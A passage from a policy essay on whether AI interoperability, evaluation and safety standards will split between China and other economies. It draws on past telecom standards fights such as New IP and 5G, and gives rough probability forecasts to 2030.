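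Faveri and colleagues also thought open standards between AI systems were unlikely to develop without government involvement, because the leading companies would protect their own products. But a month after they finished, MCP came under shared ownership. Their concern still partly holds, since large companies can use a shared protocol to attract customers to products that are otherwise closed. Google's charitable arm paid for their work, and Google has an interest in the subject because it created A2A.

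Other critics object to standards bodies making value judgements at all. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the EU's AI Act would take place in the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which have little experience with fundamental rights. Wasi and colleagues answer this kind of objection by having laws define what is acceptable and standards specify how a company demonstrates it. They propose a machine-readable label for each AI system, showing its measured bias and energy use and where its data came from.

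The two are hard to separate in practice. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group are qualified but only 25 in the second. A program that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors in either group, so it satisfies a measure called equalized odds. But it selects the second group at half the rate of the first, so it fails a common American test for disparate impact, under which that ratio should be at least four fifths. Whether the program counts as fair depends on the choice of measure, and engineering knowledge can't settle that choice.

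Wasi and colleagues accept that no definition of fairness is universally correct and want companies to explain which measure they chose. A standards body can usefully define each measure so that everyone calculates it the same way. Legislators or regulators should then decide which measure a company has to meet and what levels of catastrophic risk are acceptable. The critics are therefore right about setting limits, but their argument is not a reason to oppose measurement standards.

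### Is one failed proposal enough evidence?

New IP was an unusually weak proposal because it had no finished protocol and its main sponsor was already the target of an American campaign. This one case is not enough to estimate how often state-backed standards fail. OSI and WAPI also failed, but the Ethernet-based MPLS tools won approval despite the IETF's opposition, and TD-SCDMA found a large market in China.

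5G is the most useful case against predicting split standards from political rivalry alone. Companies from the United States and China kept working on one standard while the two countries were in a trade war and Huawei was under American sanctions.

Three conditions seem to have helped Huawei and Qualcomm agree on codes for 5G. Both belonged to 3GPP, so neither had to accept a text written by the other side. They also had something to trade, and each got a code it had backed into every 5G phone. Both earned money from royalties and access to a world market when their rivals adopted the standard. New IP met none of these conditions, because its sponsors had bypassed the IETF and offered little to the operators and manufacturers that would have had to pay for it.

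The New IP case is more useful for identifying the conditions that favor a common AI standard than for forecasting whether one will emerge. A common standard is more likely where the main rivals are on the same committee, can trade concessions, and profit from each other's adoption. Agent protocols could meet the last condition, since an agent is worth more if it can deal with more companies. Safety limits don't meet it, because developers earn no royalties when a competitor adopts a safeguard.

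### Separate predictions for three kinds of standard

The table applies these conditions through the end of 2030. Two standards count as rivals if each is widely used in at least one large economy and meeting one does not satisfy the other. The percentages are rough judgements because there are too few past cases to calculate them from.

| | Interoperability | Evaluation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
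| Likely forum | Industry foundations, with the IETF for the layers underneath | Institutes and industry groups for methods; SC 42 for general measures; national bodies for official tests | National and EU law, with promises by developers |
| Likely line of division | China's domestic market against most others, mainly over agents' identities | Which answers count as unsafe, and who may run secret tests | How much risk each government accepts |
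| Chance of two rival standards | About 40% | About 80% | About 50%; otherwise probably no standard with real limits |
| Observation that would refute the prediction | A protocol designed at the ITU becomes the usual way to connect agents in several large economies | American and Chinese authorities accept the same test result for a leading model | The United States and China both make the same international risk limit binding on their developers |

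Most of the record to date was known when these predictions were made, so it is a weak test of them. It can still show whether any of them already looks doubtful.

### Agent protocols so far

China has gone further towards a rival agent protocol than the simple analogy with New IP would suggest. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Chinese standards authority announced seven national documents on connecting agents, which introduce a domestic system called the Agent Interconnection Protocols (AIP). Officials said they wanted to connect isolated agents, make agents easier to trace and reduce the cost of innovation. They also pointed out that there was no international consensus on managing agents' identities.

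CESI led the work with Huawei, Tsinghua University and about 30 other organizations, according to 科技日报's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026). The article, from a Chinese science newspaper, refers to eight documents but lists only seven subjects, from identity codes to the use of tools. Huawei was again helping to design a protocol with government support, but this time the sponsors started with national standards in China. Neither the IETF nor any foreign government had a vote, so the premise about blocking did not apply.

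The documents are non-mandatory guidance, and the evidence of adoption is thin. The same article lists 27 organizations in a pilot that began in December 2025 and includes the software company Inspur's claim that it has tested the standards in real business use. However, Inspur helped write the standards, and the article gives no figures for use. In July the AI subcommittee of TC28 met in Beijing to speed up adoption, as 王 and 曹 report, so its organizers evidently did not expect publication alone to bring adoption. The government can push harder. In May three agencies called for wider use of agent protocol standards, and according to ANSI's summer newsletter, China has recently been converting guidance documents into recommended national standards.

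Agents could work with two protocols more easily than routers could. A gateway can translate a request from one message format to another, and a company can add support for both through a software update. Identity is harder to translate because it depends on trust. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, describes the Chinese plan as a unified identity system for agents. If a Chinese manufacturer's agent places an order with a German supplier, a gateway can convert the order, but the supplier still has to decide whether to trust the organization that issued the agent's identity. Any lasting split is therefore more likely to be over who vouches for agents than over message formats. New IP's identifiers raised a similar question about who could trace a user.

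The protocols are not fully settled outside China either. Faveri and colleagues described an "AI protocol war" among the protocols MCP, A2A and ACP. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, was still asking in October how companies should make sense of MCP, A2A and ARD. Some of this competition is only apparent, because MCP and A2A mostly do different jobs.

In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (2026), Flanagan found less duplication than she expected between the IETF and the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes web standards. The IETF has received some proposals on connecting AI agents. One of them, *CDI-Agent* (2026), is a draft on how agents in different organizations could establish trust. Anyone may post such a draft, so it is evidence of interest in the subject but not of IETF support.

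The Agentic AI Foundation, which owns MCP, has shown how quickly it can change a protocol. Its *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones. The new version removes the opening exchange in which an assistant and a server set up a session, so any of a company's servers can answer the next request. This change came 20 months after Anthropic published MCP, whereas the move to IPv6 is still incomplete after three decades. If replacing a protocol is this easy, early adoption protects MCP less than it protected IP, and a better rival would have more of a chance. That is one reason to put the chance of a lasting second standard as high as 40%. The main reason to keep it below half is that WAPI and OSI also had official support and test users.

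### Evaluations so far

The record on evaluation fits the prediction of a split on some subjects. SC 42 members already share definitions of accuracy, precision and recall, which have no obvious political content, but they disagree about what a model should refuse to say. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from CAICT, the research institute under China's industry ministry. The benchmark's "sensitive politics" category covers territorial sovereignty, historical issues and major national policies. A tester in Beijing could mark a model down for a neutral summary of the dispute over Taiwan's status that a tester in Paris would consider correct.

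The same two testers would probably agree that a model should not explain how to make a nerve agent. A common standard is therefore more realistic for weapons and hacking than for "safety" in general, and negotiators would do well to treat these subjects separately. Agreeing on a standard would still be difficult, because tests on weapons and hacking are also the ones that most need to stay secret.

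The network of institutes does not include China, and even its members have no procedure for recognizing one another's results. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds a long-term divergence between American and Chinese research and recommends interoperable rules and evaluations to limit the damage. It also notes that China is not a member of the OECD, which does much of the work on common AI principles. Patterns of research collaboration are only indirect evidence about standards, since Huawei and Qualcomm agreed on 5G without being research partners.

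The incident channel between the United States and China could provide the first evidence against the prediction. If the two governments agree on how to record what a model did, they will have a small common standard for reporting, which they could extend to tests. Even with a shared form, each side could still reject the other's results.

### Safety limits so far

No international standards body has yet set a limit on what a frontier model may do. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated Cihon's observation that standards work had focused on market efficiency and ethics, and expressed hope that the institutes could help fill the gap in frontier safety standards.

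Existing limits come from governments and developers. TC260's percentages and the EU's code of practice do not yet compete directly, because TC260's requirements mostly concern the content of ordinary services, while the code deals with catastrophic risks. They could compete if the European Commission turns the code into formal standards and China writes limits for the same risks.

A serious accident could change this quickly. Governments that now see limits as a burden on their own developers might decide that an uncontrolled foreign model is more dangerous, and they would have only a few companies to regulate. They would want a text to adopt, and one that engineers had already tested would have a large advantage over a new proposal, as TCP/IP had over OSI. So a draft may be worth writing even if no government will accept it today.
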